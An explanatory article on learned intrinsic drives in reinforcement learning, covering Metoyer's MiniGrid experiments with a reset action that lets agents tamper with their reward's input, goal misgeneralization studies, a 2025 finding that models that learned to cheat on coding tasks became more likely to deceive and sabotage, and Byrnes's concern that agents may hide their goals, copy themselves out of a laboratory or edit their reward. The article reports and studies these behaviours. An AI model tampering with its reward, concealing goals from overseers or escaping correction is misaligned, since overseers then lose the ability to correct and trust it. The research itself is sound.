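*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses two tasks from MiniGrid, the Farama Foundation's collection of grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. The reward is 1 − 0.9·t/T for success after t of the T allowed steps, and 0 for failure.

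To help the agent find this rare reward, Metoyer added needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A view the agent hasn't yet seen in the episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object sets the need to grasp to zero, and opening or closing a door does the same for the need to open. In KeyCorridor, only keys and the locked door count. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives the task reward plus the fall in the drive.

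One of MiniGrid's seven actions, "done", does nothing in either task. In some runs, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero, so taking it on the first step gave a reward of 0.75.

| Task | Need growth per step | Advantage normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
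| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Advantage normalization, a common PPO setting, rescales the estimates of how good each action was so that they have the same spread in every small batch of experience. Each row compares training runs with the same 20 random seeds.

With normalization on, agents with no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Compared with that baseline, the drive helped a lot without the reset and hurt with it. The nine agents that failed without the reset at growth 1/40 did so for a different reason. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again.

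### Why the total reward has a ceiling

Write D_t for the drive at step t. The intrinsic reward at each step is D_t − D_{t+1}, so over an episode of T steps the rewards add up to

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T

In this telescoping sum, every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus and once with a plus, so it cancels, leaving D_0 − D_T. Since D_T is never negative, the total can't exceed D_0.

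With discounting, the sum works out as in Keramati and Gutkin's stability result, except that it stops after T steps:

G = D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^(t−1) D_t − γ^(T−1) D_T

None of the amounts subtracted from D_0 can be negative, so the ceiling is still D_0. The reset doesn't raise it, because zero is an ordinary value of the drive, but it does let the agent reach the ceiling at once. Pressing it on the first step sets D_1 to 0 and gives a reward of D_0. After that the agent can't gain any more overall, because it loses at least as much reward when a need grows back as it gains from the next press.

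An agent that never solves the task therefore gets at most 0.75 per episode. Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, earns 0.98 from the task alone before discounting. When needs grow fast, though, the agent also loses intrinsic reward on the way to the goal, so Metoyer compared the totals directly on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best solution was worth at least 1.46 on every layout. It included one or two presses of the reset and still reached the goal.

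Metoyer made this comparison after the experiments, and it applies to an agent that can see the whole grid. It shows that, for such an agent, abandoning the task was never the best policy. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on reward in brains and machines, argues that bounded objectives are likely to be safer because they weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour. In these tasks the bound removed the incentive to give up on the goal, but the agents still failed to learn the task.

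### The agents never learned the task

According to the training logs in the first preprint, most of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset never learned the task. Of these agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but only 2 went on to solve the task. Another 7 partly learned it before their success declined, and the remaining 70 reached the goal by chance and never learned from it. The second preprint's summary of this result is different: the agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task.

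The final behaviour of the agents with a reset was close to random. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and for seven equally likely actions it is 1.95. These agents had a median entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting. The reset made up 6% to 10% of their actions when needs grew slowly and 19% to 27% when needs grew faster, compared with 14% for an agent acting at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

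Even so, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum intrinsic reward. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an almost random agent presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it learns little from the intrinsic reward except when to press. The frequent small rewards then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

The formula suggests a further reason, which is that the reset removes the rewards that would have led the agent towards the key and the door. At the start of an episode, picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.25. Seven steps after a reset, with growth of 1/160, the need to grasp has risen only to 0.04, and picking up the key gives a reward of 0.002.

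Adding a penalty for each press restored learning. With growth at 1/160 and normalization on, a penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3 of 20, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 each raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1.

That was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the results did not support. Metoyer pre-registered the predictions, writing them down before each round of experiments, and reports all of them. From the third round on, Metoyer also recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint lets a reader check that the file matches the one described, but the date Metoyer wrote it is self-reported.

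### Searching over twelve numbers

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) then used a search to choose the drive. There are four needs, each relieved by one type of event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or a "toggle" (changing the state of a door or opening a box). Any object or door will do.

Each need has three adjustable numbers. Its weight lies between −1 and 1, and a negative weight turns relief into a penalty. Its relief, between 0 and 1, is how much the event lowers the need. Its refill rate is either zero or between 1/640 and 1/20 per step. All needs start at 0.5, and the drive is the weighted sum of their squares.

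Metoyer compared two ways of choosing these twelve numbers, trying 120 sets with each. One was random search. The other was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which also tunes the constants in InterEvolve. It tried its sets in 12 generations of ten. CMA-ES samples from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts towards the better candidates and reshapes to match them. If the good candidates tend to combine a high pickup weight with a low refill rate, the next generation will contain more such combinations. CMA-ES also widens the whole distribution when its recent moves point the same way and narrows it when they don't.

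Metoyer scored each candidate by training new agents under it on two tasks, DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, in which the agent has to fetch a box from behind a locked door. For each agent, Metoyer averaged the success rate over training. This average, called the area under the learning curve, is the outer goal of the search. An agent that succeeds from the beginning would score 1, and one that learns late scores low even if it ends up perfect.

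With 240 candidates, two tasks and three seeds per task, the search took 1,440 training runs. Metoyer then tested the top three candidates from each method on ten fresh seeds per task, which took another 120 runs. The total of 1,560 runs cost about $22 in rented computing.

| Method | Candidate | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
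| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 57 (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

On the fresh seeds, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. The drop looks like a winner's curse. Scores based on three seeds are noisy, so the highest of many such scores are probably partly due to luck. But this should have lowered the random finalists' scores too. The fresh seeds may have suited the random finalists better. Metoyer did not test either explanation.

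Random search may have done well because few of the choices matter much. Random candidates with a positive toggle weight scored 0.204 on average, compared with 0.068 for the others, and the pattern was similar for pickup weights. Candidates also tended to score higher when their needs for these two events never refilled. If only these four yes-or-no choices matter, one random candidate in 16 gets them all right, which is seven or eight out of 120. Metoyer found these patterns after seeing the results and labels them exploratory.

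### What the selected rewards pay for

Metoyer froze the numbers in the candidate selected from each method. The first event of each type gives a reward equal to the weight times the fall in the squared need. For example, if that event reduces a need from 0.5 to 0, the reward is a quarter of the weight.

| First event in an episode | CMA-ES reward: weight | CMA-ES reward: payment | Random-search reward: weight | Random-search reward: payment |
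|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.14 | 0.368 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.24 | −0.106 | Slightly below 0 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.10 | 0.399 | 0.10 |

Under the CMA-ES reward, a single pickup, drop or toggle empties the corresponding need, which never refills. A second pickup in the same episode gives no reward, so the agent gains nothing by picking up the key repeatedly. The need for new views takes 258 steps to fill from 0 to 1. After the first new view empties it, this need adds a small penalty for going a long time without seeing anything new, and the next new view cancels that penalty.

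The largest intrinsic reward is for dropping something, an action that the Farama Foundation lists as unused in DoorKey. UnlockPickup does require a drop, because the agent can carry only one object and has to put down the key before it can take the box. The drop reward also affects what agents do in DoorKey. An agent that never drops anything can collect at most 0.40 of intrinsic reward per episode, the sum of the other three rewards. In a later test, 20 agents averaged 0.59, so roughly 80% or more of episodes must have included a drop. A drop earns 0.24, while the extra step reduces the task reward by about 0.001.

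These weights support only limited conclusions. The random-search reward gives almost nothing for a pickup and slightly penalises drops, yet it did about as well on the training tasks. Among the random candidates, those with a positive drop weight scored lower on average than those with a negative one.

### Transfer to a new task

Metoyer had kept a third task, KeyCorridorS3R2, out of the search. In this task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, an object lies behind a locked door, and the agent must explore to find the key in another room. Metoyer chose the task by a fixed rule that excluded tasks on which simpler methods did too well or hardly learned at all. KeyCorridorS3R2 barely qualified, with a score of 0.053 against a minimum of 0.05.

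Twenty new agents learned each task under each of five rewards. Episodic novelty pays a small bonus for views the agent has rarely seen in the current episode. The hand-written reward is the one from the first study, with growth of 1/160. Each cell gives the average area under the learning curve, followed by the number of agents that were succeeding at least 90% of the time by the end:

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new) | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) |
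|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004; 0 of 20 | 0.286; 8 of 20 | 0.003; 0 of 20 |
| Episodic novelty | 0.064; 0 of 20 | 0.603; 17 of 20 | 0.006; 0 of 20 |
| Random-search | 0.298; 0 of 20 | 0.867; 20 of 20 | 0.294; 3 of 20 |
| CMA-ES | 0.457; 4 of 20 | 0.837; 20 of 20 | 0.349; 8 of 20 |
| Hand-written | 0.768; 20 of 20 | 0.903; 20 of 20 | 0.073; 1 of 20 |

This time Metoyer posted the protocol, including every planned test, in a public repository before the search began. The main prediction was that the CMA-ES reward would produce a larger area on the new task than the task reward alone, episodic novelty or the random-search reward. It did in all three comparisons, by margins well above the minimum Metoyer had set. On the training tasks, the CMA-ES reward beat the task reward alone and episodic novelty, but the two predictions that it would beat the random-search reward failed. Metoyer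 compared only one reward from each search method, so the results can't show which method is better.

The area counts partial success, and most agents under the CMA-ES reward learned the new task only partly. The difference between 4 solved runs and 0 would not be significant by itself (p = 0.053 in an exploratory test).

The hand-written reward solved the new task in every run, though Metoyer included it only as a reference and registered no test of it. It had an advantage in KeyCorridor, where it gives reward only for picking up a key and for opening the door that starts out locked. The CMA-ES reward is given for opening the first door of any kind. That could be the door of the room with the key, and unlocking the second door would then add no reward. Metoyer offers this as a possible explanation but can't confirm it, because the saved records don't include door events. The need to open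 the locked door also refills in the hand-written reward, which could account for some of the difference.

On UnlockPickup, the hand-written reward also had to rely on generic events, and it did far worse than the CMA-ES reward. Searched drives can therefore beat a hand-written reward, but on the new task, knowing which events mattered probably helped more than the search did. The evidence for transfer is still weak, because there was only one new task and it was built from the same elements as the training tasks.

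### The reset returns

For the last test, Metoyer trained 40 new agents on DoorKey under the frozen CMA-ES reward and gave half of them a "done" action that set every need to zero. Using terms from Everitt and Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Metoyer classifies this as tampering with the reward function's input, since the function itself stays the same.

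All the weights are positive, so the ceiling from the first study applies here too. It equals the starting drive:

(0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) × 0.5² = 0.64

A press on the first step yields this full amount. Because the amount is positive, the protocol required Metoyer to predict that learning would collapse.

| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average area under the learning curve | 0.829 | 0.136 |
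| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of actions that were presses, end of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

The fall in the average area is the registered result. The other rows are descriptive, as is the comparison with agents that had only the task reward, whose average of 0.286 came from different seeds. As in the first study, a drive that the agent could reset did worse than no drive. The agents with a reset collected 0.045 more intrinsic reward per episode but lost most of the task reward, which is worth up to 1. They also pressed the reset button less often than an agent acting at random would, so the loss again came from failing to learn the task, not from a preference for pressing the button.

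The frozen numbers help explain the collapse. The rewards for the first pickup, drop and toggle total 0.50, and these needs never refill, so a single press cancels all three for the rest of the episode. An agent that acts at random presses about once every seven steps, often before it has reached the key, and after that it has little besides the task reward to learn from. This would lower agents' performance to about what they achieve with the task reward alone, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than that.

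The search couldn't have selected against this weakness, because no candidate was tested with a reset action. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the worlds where the search takes place. With this type of drive, that could make it harder for agents to learn. Pressing reset on the first step gives a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the weights, so the reward is zero only if negative weights offset the positive ones, and positive weights on pickups and toggles seemed to help agents learn.

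The result might also depend on which reward Metoyer tested. For the random-search reward, the same calculation gives an agent only 0.175 for pressing reset on the first step, but Metoyer did not train any agents with both that reward and a reset. In both studies, every agent that could reset its needs had the action from the first step of training, and in this second test using it never carried a penalty. Neither study tested how an agent that had already learned the task would respond to a new reset action.

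## What learning the drives changes about the system's goals

Agents trained with the drive that Metoyer's CMA-ES search found usually dropped something in DoorKey, although no step of the task requires it and nobody had intended the behavior.

With a learned drive, the outer goal, the drive, and the acquired goal can differ from one another. The acquired goal is what the agent comes to pursue after learning under the drive.

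### From fitness to a bakery

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies in later generations, so fitness plays the part of the outer goal. Evolution has no intentions, so "goal" here means only the measure by which variants win or lose. Our ancestors ate ripe fruit, which is both sweet and rich in energy, and genes that made sweetness rewarding spread, producing the taste for sugar, which is the drive. A child born with it eats cake, learns which shops sell it, gets praise for baking, and at thirty plans to open a bakery, which is an acquired goal.

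| | A human life | Metoyer's agents in DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Outer goal | Copies of genes in later generations | Success rate during training on two tasks |
| Drive | Sweet food is rewarding | Rewards for new views, pickups, drops and toggles |
| Acquired goal | Opening a bakery | Reaching the goal square, usually after dropping something |

The plan involves leases, ovens and loans, and no gene represents any of these. It also draws on several drives, such as a wish for approval, so nobody could infer the taste for sugar from the plan alone.

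Each of the three can change without the others. Contraception lowered the number of children people have but didn't change their taste for sugar. A baker who loses her sense of taste to an illness may still open her shop. Bankruptcy can end the plan without changing how cake tastes.

An acquired goal can oppose the drive. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and in effect change their own drive to suit their goal.

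### Why the score can leave the drive undecided

The argument that learning the drive adds a gap has four steps:

1. A search selects drives by their effects on the outer goal in the training worlds.
2. Many different drives have the same effects there.
3. Those drives have different effects in other worlds.
4. The score therefore gives no reason to pick the drive that would also work in the other worlds.

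Suppose the outer goal is the number of calories an agent eats, and every food in the training world is exactly as sweet as it is nourishing. The candidate drives give the reward

r_c = c · sweetness + (1 − c) · calories

where c lies between 0 and 1. Since sweetness equals calories in training, r_c equals calories whatever the value of c. All the agents behave alike and get the same score. The gradient of the score with respect to c is zero, so a gradient method would leave c where it started, and a random search would settle it by chance.

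After training, the agent might have to choose between a fruit with a sweetness of 8 and 8 calories and a saccharin drink with a sweetness of 10 and no calories. The fruit gives a reward of 8 under every candidate drive. The drink gives 10c, where c is the drive's weight on sweetness, so the agent takes the drink if c is above 0.8. Whether the agent gets any calories therefore depends on c, which had no effect in training.

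Metoyer's two selected rewards come close to such a tie. They did about equally well on DoorKey, although one rewards drops and the other slightly penalises them. On the new task, the one that rewards drops did clearly better. The tie doesn't have to be exact, because scores based on a few seeds are too noisy to reveal small differences.

A search can determine the parts of a drive that affect the score. In the hungry-thirsty domain, for example, agents scored clearly higher with a small penalty for thirst. The argument applies to the remaining parts.

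### Broader training, simpler drives and direct tests

Adding the saccharin drink to the training world only partly solves the problem. If the agent faces the choice at a fraction ε of its meals, drives with c above 0.8 lose an average of 8ε calories per meal, and the search can reject them. But all the drives with c between 0 and 0.8 still score the same. If someone later invents a drink with a sweetness of 20, the threshold falls to 0.4, and drives with c between 0.4 and 0.8 fail despite passing the earlier test. Broader training narrows the range of surviving drives only along the features that vary across the training worlds. Rare cases also have little effect on the average. With ε at 0.01, the loss is 0.08 calories per meal, or 1% of a fruit.

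A preference for simple drives would break the remaining ties, and some searches include one. Alet and colleagues, for example, allowed at most seven operations. But the simplest drive may be the wrong one. A drive that rewards sweetness needs only a taste sensor, so it may be simpler than the intended drive for calories, which requires measuring the food's effects after the agent swallows it. Preferring simplicity helps only if the designer has supplied features that make the intended drive simple.

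Designers can also test the drive without training an agent, by giving the drive function a description of the drink and checking the reward it returns. This would reveal c immediately, but only if the designer had thought of saccharin. It also wouldn't show how the agent would behave, because that depends on what the agent learns from the reward.

Testing the trained agent covers this last step. In *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes says researchers normally train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result. He thinks this works well for now but expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is pursuing. The small-world experiments can't show whether he is right, because their agents have no way of knowing that anyone might correct them.

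Another reply is that differences elsewhere may not matter. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations have to produce safe behaviour only on the inputs it actually meets that give it an option to go rogue. By that standard, a drive with c = 0.5 is good enough in a world where no drink has a sweetness above 16. The essay concedes that an AI with long-term aims might still find a harmful strategy that its other motivations happen not to rule out.

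### Why a hand-written drive isn't enough either

A hand-written drive doesn't determine the goal an agent acquires. Suppose the designer rewards calories alone, so c = 0. An agent that tastes food before digesting it and has eaten only fruit will learn that sweetness predicts reward. It will take the first saccharin drink it finds, just like an agent whose drive rewards sweetness.

The agent with the calorie drive then gets no reward, and if it is still learning, its estimate of the drink falls. The agent with the sweetness drive gets a reward of 10, which gives it reason to drink more. An error in the drive is usually worse than an error of the same size in what the agent learned from it, because experience can correct a wrong estimate but reinforces the behavior that a wrong drive rewards.

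The correction works only if the agent keeps learning and people can undo its first mistake. Byrnes points out that an update comes too late if the agent has already carried out certain plans, such as copying itself out of the laboratory or editing its own reward function.

### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though its reward was correct. In the best-known experiments, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents mostly ran past it to the end. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

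In another test, agents got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means to the reward.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar case the same year. Their agent had learned to follow a partner who visited coloured spheres in the right order. When they gave it a partner who visited them in the wrong order, it kept following and collecting negative rewards.

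People wrote the rewards in all these experiments, and the rewards were correct. The experiments therefore show that an agent's acquired goal can differ from its drive even when the drive is not learned.

In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two training aims, which bears on how to close that gap. The first is to maximise average reward over the training worlds. The second is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in a given world. They proved that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately achieves the first aim, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In their grid worlds, training methods that select levels with high regret were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always succeed.

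The saccharin example shows why. A drive with c above 0.8 loses an average of only 8ε calories per meal, which vanishes as the drink becomes rare, but its regret at a meal with the drink is 8 calories however rare such meals are. A search for drives could apply the same idea by scoring each candidate on the world where it does worst. Singh and colleagues averaged over worlds instead, as did Metoyer. A worst-case score would still cover only the worlds that somebody includes.

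Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that the goal a system acquires can depend on more than the reward. A language model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in unrelated tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

There is much less evidence on agents with learned drives. In 2026, Metoyer trained new agents for every combination of task and drive, so the results measure how well a drive transfers to a new task. Measuring how an acquired goal transfers would instead require moving an already trained agent to a new task.

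### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes has a detailed theory of how innate drives turn into goals like the bakery. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and starts out with no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and other training signals. According to an essay on the theory in the magazine Asterisk, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

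In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes claims that all human desires come directly or indirectly from these rewards, including desires for compassion and justice. This needs some explanation, because the steering subsystem has no concept of justice, or of a bakery. His proposal works roughly like this:

1. An innate circuit produces a signal when something sweet touches the tongue.
2. In the learning subsystem, a predictor that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor learns to forecast that signal from whatever the person is perceiving or thinking.
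3. After enough cake, the thought of cake alone raises the forecast.
4. The steering subsystem combines the forecast with facts about the body, such as hunger, and computes how rewarding the thought is.
5. Plans made up of such thoughts gain value, and the person chooses the plan with the most.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or more of these predictors, for responses such as laughing, crying and goosebumps. His earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes how the hypothalamus raises the value of plans that involve eating when a person is hungry and lowers it when the person is too full. Behaviour can then change without new learning, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' networks.

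The same essay explains why such an agent usually doesn't aim at the reward itself. Byrnes compares the learning rule to a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected. A standard equation from the psychology of learning shows the effect:

Δw_i = α · x_i · (r − Σ_j w_j x_j)

Here x_i is 1 if thought i is present and 0 otherwise, w_i is the value the agent has learned for it, α is a step size and r is the reward. Suppose candy always gives a reward of 1, and a child has learned a value of 1 for it. Years later she reads that candy sets off a reward signal in her brain. The thought of candy already predicts the whole reward, so the term in brackets is zero, and the thought of the signal gains no value. If both thoughts had been present from the start, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5. Byrnes therefore thinks an agent may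 come to want reward to some extent, alongside the other things it has learned to want.

*The technical alignment problem* concludes that a closer match between the drive and the acquired goal isn't always an improvement. If an agent's value function predicted rewards perfectly, it would give a high value to a plan to tamper with the reward. A designer will usually prefer a value function that disagrees with the drive and gives that plan a low value. A closer match is even less likely to help when a search produced the drive and nobody has found its flaws yet.

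The biological evidence is suggestive. *Asterisk* cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution specified the steering part in detail and left the rest to learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor.

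These findings are evidence that many specialised training signals exist, but they don't show that the predictors work as Byrnes describes. *Asterisk* is sympathetic to the theory but says that its biological and algorithmic details are not fully worked out. It adds that the theory may have little relevance to AI safety if large language models reach general intelligence without this kind of design. Byrnes doubts that they will.

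### The case for designing reward functions

Byrnes argues that reward function design should be its own research field. The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has a very large effect. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and swapping the two numbers would train it to be very good at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, with thousands of papers on how rewards change the brain and almost none on what makes something rewarding.

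Byrnes worries most about rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying applies only when somebody detects the lie, so it is also a penalty for getting caught. Both descriptions fit every penalty the agent has received, and an agent that learns to avoid getting caught becomes a better liar. Byrnes would rather have rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts work this way and hopes researchers can learn from them, but he has no finished design.

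Automated search doesn't remove the need for this work, because people still choose which set of reward functions to search. Singh and colleagues call this set R, and a search can't find anything better than the best reward function in it. Byrnes imagines a family of reward functions with 100 adjustable numbers, in which every setting produces a dangerous AI. Any search over that family would return a dangerous AI.

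He does leave a role for search. People would write the form of the drives, and a search would set their strengths from data. Humans vary in how strong their drives are, and he thinks people at either extreme tend to do badly. He sees no way to find the right values in between except by trial. Metoyer's search worked this way, with a person choosing the four events and the formula and the search setting twelve numbers.

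The middle position keeps the drive readable because each number has a known meaning, but it restricts the agent's goals less than it may seem to. A weight close to zero nearly removes a need, and a negative weight reverses its effect. The strengths also suit the worlds where they were tuned. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that turns out compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to humans.

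### A few generic drives or many specific ones

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks much less needs specifying. Byrnes recounts in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that Cannell coined the term "universal learning machine" in 2015 to describe a brain that is mostly one general learner rather than a collection of separately evolved abilities.

In an exchange of comments with Byrnes, Cannell argued that the main human drives are curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future:

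E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

I is the mutual information, in bits, between the agent's action A and the next state S′. Empowerment is its maximum over all possible action probabilities p(a). An agent whose four moves lead to four different squares has 2 bits of empowerment, while an agent in a locked box has 0.

Cannell argues that hunger, thirst and pain couldn't train a whole brain because they quickly stop giving a signal once the body has what it needs, whereas a generic drive gives a signal all the time. On this view, people seek status because it is empowering, and they learn to avoid death because it would end all their options. He also accepts a few innate social circuits, such as anger and empathy, and he explains revenge as the result of an angry person's planning.

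Byrnes replied that people sometimes take revenge even when it wrecks everything else they want, which suggests a specific drive. He also pointed out that newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans never do, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Its later value depends on a future that a newborn can't foresee, so a general calculation of empowerment would give the same result for both species. Cannell answered that estimates of empowerment always depend on what the animal currently knows, some of which can be innate. This narrows the disagreement, because innate knowledge about flapping would have much the same effect as a drive to flap.

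Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about curiosity. Byrnes fears that a purely curious agent might study the patterns in pebbles forever, so he would add a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell thinks empowerment avoids the problem.

The experiments with small agents give limited support for specific drives over generic ones. On Metoyer's new task, the hand-written drive tied to keys and the locked door did far better than a bonus for novelty. But those agents had a short time to learn one task, and a generic drive may do better over a longer period, such as the decades a person has.

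The two are closer on safety. Both think an AI could be highly capable without any empathy, and Cannell calls curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe by themselves. If he is right about the brain, a designer has fewer drive strengths to set, and so fewer chances to get one wrong, but more of the agent's goals will depend on what it happens to experience.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree most sharply about social drives that evolve in a simulation. Byrnes expects such drives to rely on rough cues for recognising other AIs, and he sees no way to predict whether humans would trigger them. Human social instincts, for example, extend to some animals but not to those on factory farms. Cannell objects that if the simulation contains realistic humans, only a strangely specific detector would separate them from real ones. He is again appealing to broader training, and his argument depends on how realistic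 the simulated humans are.

### Human evolution as evidence

Alignment Forum's *Inner Alignment* gives the usual evolutionary argument: evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans use birth control to enjoy sex without having children. The term "inner alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that become optimisers with goals of their own.

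The example shows that selecting for an outer goal can produce drives, and then goals, that depart from that outer goal when the world changes. Because it is a single case, we can't infer from it how often this happens or how large the departure will be.

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Humans have one of the highest fitness scores of any species, and almost certainly the fastest growing, so Cannell argues that evolution aligned brains with fitness well enough. This is true so far, but fertility has fallen below replacement level in many countries, and drives that served the outer goal for a hundred thousand years may stop doing so.

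Another objection is that machine training doesn't resemble evolution. In most training, people write the reward and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the policy directly. Evolution adjusts a genome, which sets the drives and the learning rules, and each life is one trial. Byrnes himself rejects evolution as a model of how people will build general AI, because he argues that automated searches contribute very little of a modern system's design. He puts the contribution of one search over neural network designs at 385 bits.

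This objection is weaker for learned drives, because an outer loop selects a reward and an agent learns under it from scratch. The comparison with evolution therefore suits Metoyer's agents better than it suits a language model.

A designer still has some advantages over evolution. The human taste for sugar evolved before saccharin existed, whereas a designer can anticipate such a substitute, add it to the training world and rerun the search within days. But evolution also has advantages, because it selected drives over an enormous number of lives in the real world, while Metoyer tested each candidate on two tasks with three seeds.

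### What the designer gives up and gains

A designer who writes a drive by hand can say what each term is for, but a term found by search may have no identifiable purpose. For example, Metoyer's CMA-ES drive rewards drops because agents trained with it scored well, and that reward might be useful, harmless or a fluke.

Failures also become harder to trace. If an agent with a hand-written drive misbehaves, the fault is in the drive or in what the agent learned from it. With a learned drive, the designer must also check the outer goal, the choice of training worlds and the search that found the drive. Byrnes says writing the steering code gives the designer complete control over how it works and a clear view of what it is doing. This is true of the code, but not of the goals an agent learns under it.

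In return, the designer only has to state the desired result, and may get a drive that makes up for the agent's limits. This can prevent many mistakes. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a faulty reward, although the outer goal was easy to state. A search that scored candidate rewards by the outer goal, with food and water in every pair of corners, would have exposed most of those errors.

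Learning the drives instead of writing them by hand is worthwhile when the outer goal is easier to state than the drives and the training worlds include the situations that matter. Both conditions hold in a small grid world. For an assistant meant to benefit its users, the outer goal is the hard part to state. Someone would have to write down a measure to stand in for it, and the search would find whatever drive scores best on that measure.

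## Drives that keep changing after deployment

No set of training worlds includes every situation, and the world keeps changing after training ends, so the designer has to decide whether the drive may change with it. A frozen drive stops changing once the system has learned it. Metoyer, for example, froze both selected rewards before testing them on a new task. An adapting drive keeps learning while the system is in use.

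An agent with a frozen drive still has needs that rise and fall, and it can still learn better ways of meeting them. Only the drive's formula stays fixed, including the weights, the set points and the events that relieve each need. A formula with memory can even allow for changes that were common in training. For example, the recurrent reward network of Zheng, Oh and colleagues kept its weights fixed within a lifetime, but its rewards turned negative shortly before the objects' values swapped.

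A frozen drive becomes outdated when the things it rewards no longer serve the outer goal. In the saccharin example, this happens to any drive that puts some weight on sweetness once a sweet enough drink with no calories becomes available. An adapting drive could lower that weight, but only if the deployed system still measures calories. If it wrongly records calories for saccharin, the updates push the weight in the wrong direction, and a drive that was fine at the end of training becomes a bad one. Testing before release is also less useful for an adapting drive, because the drive may change after the test.

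### Controllers that last longer near food

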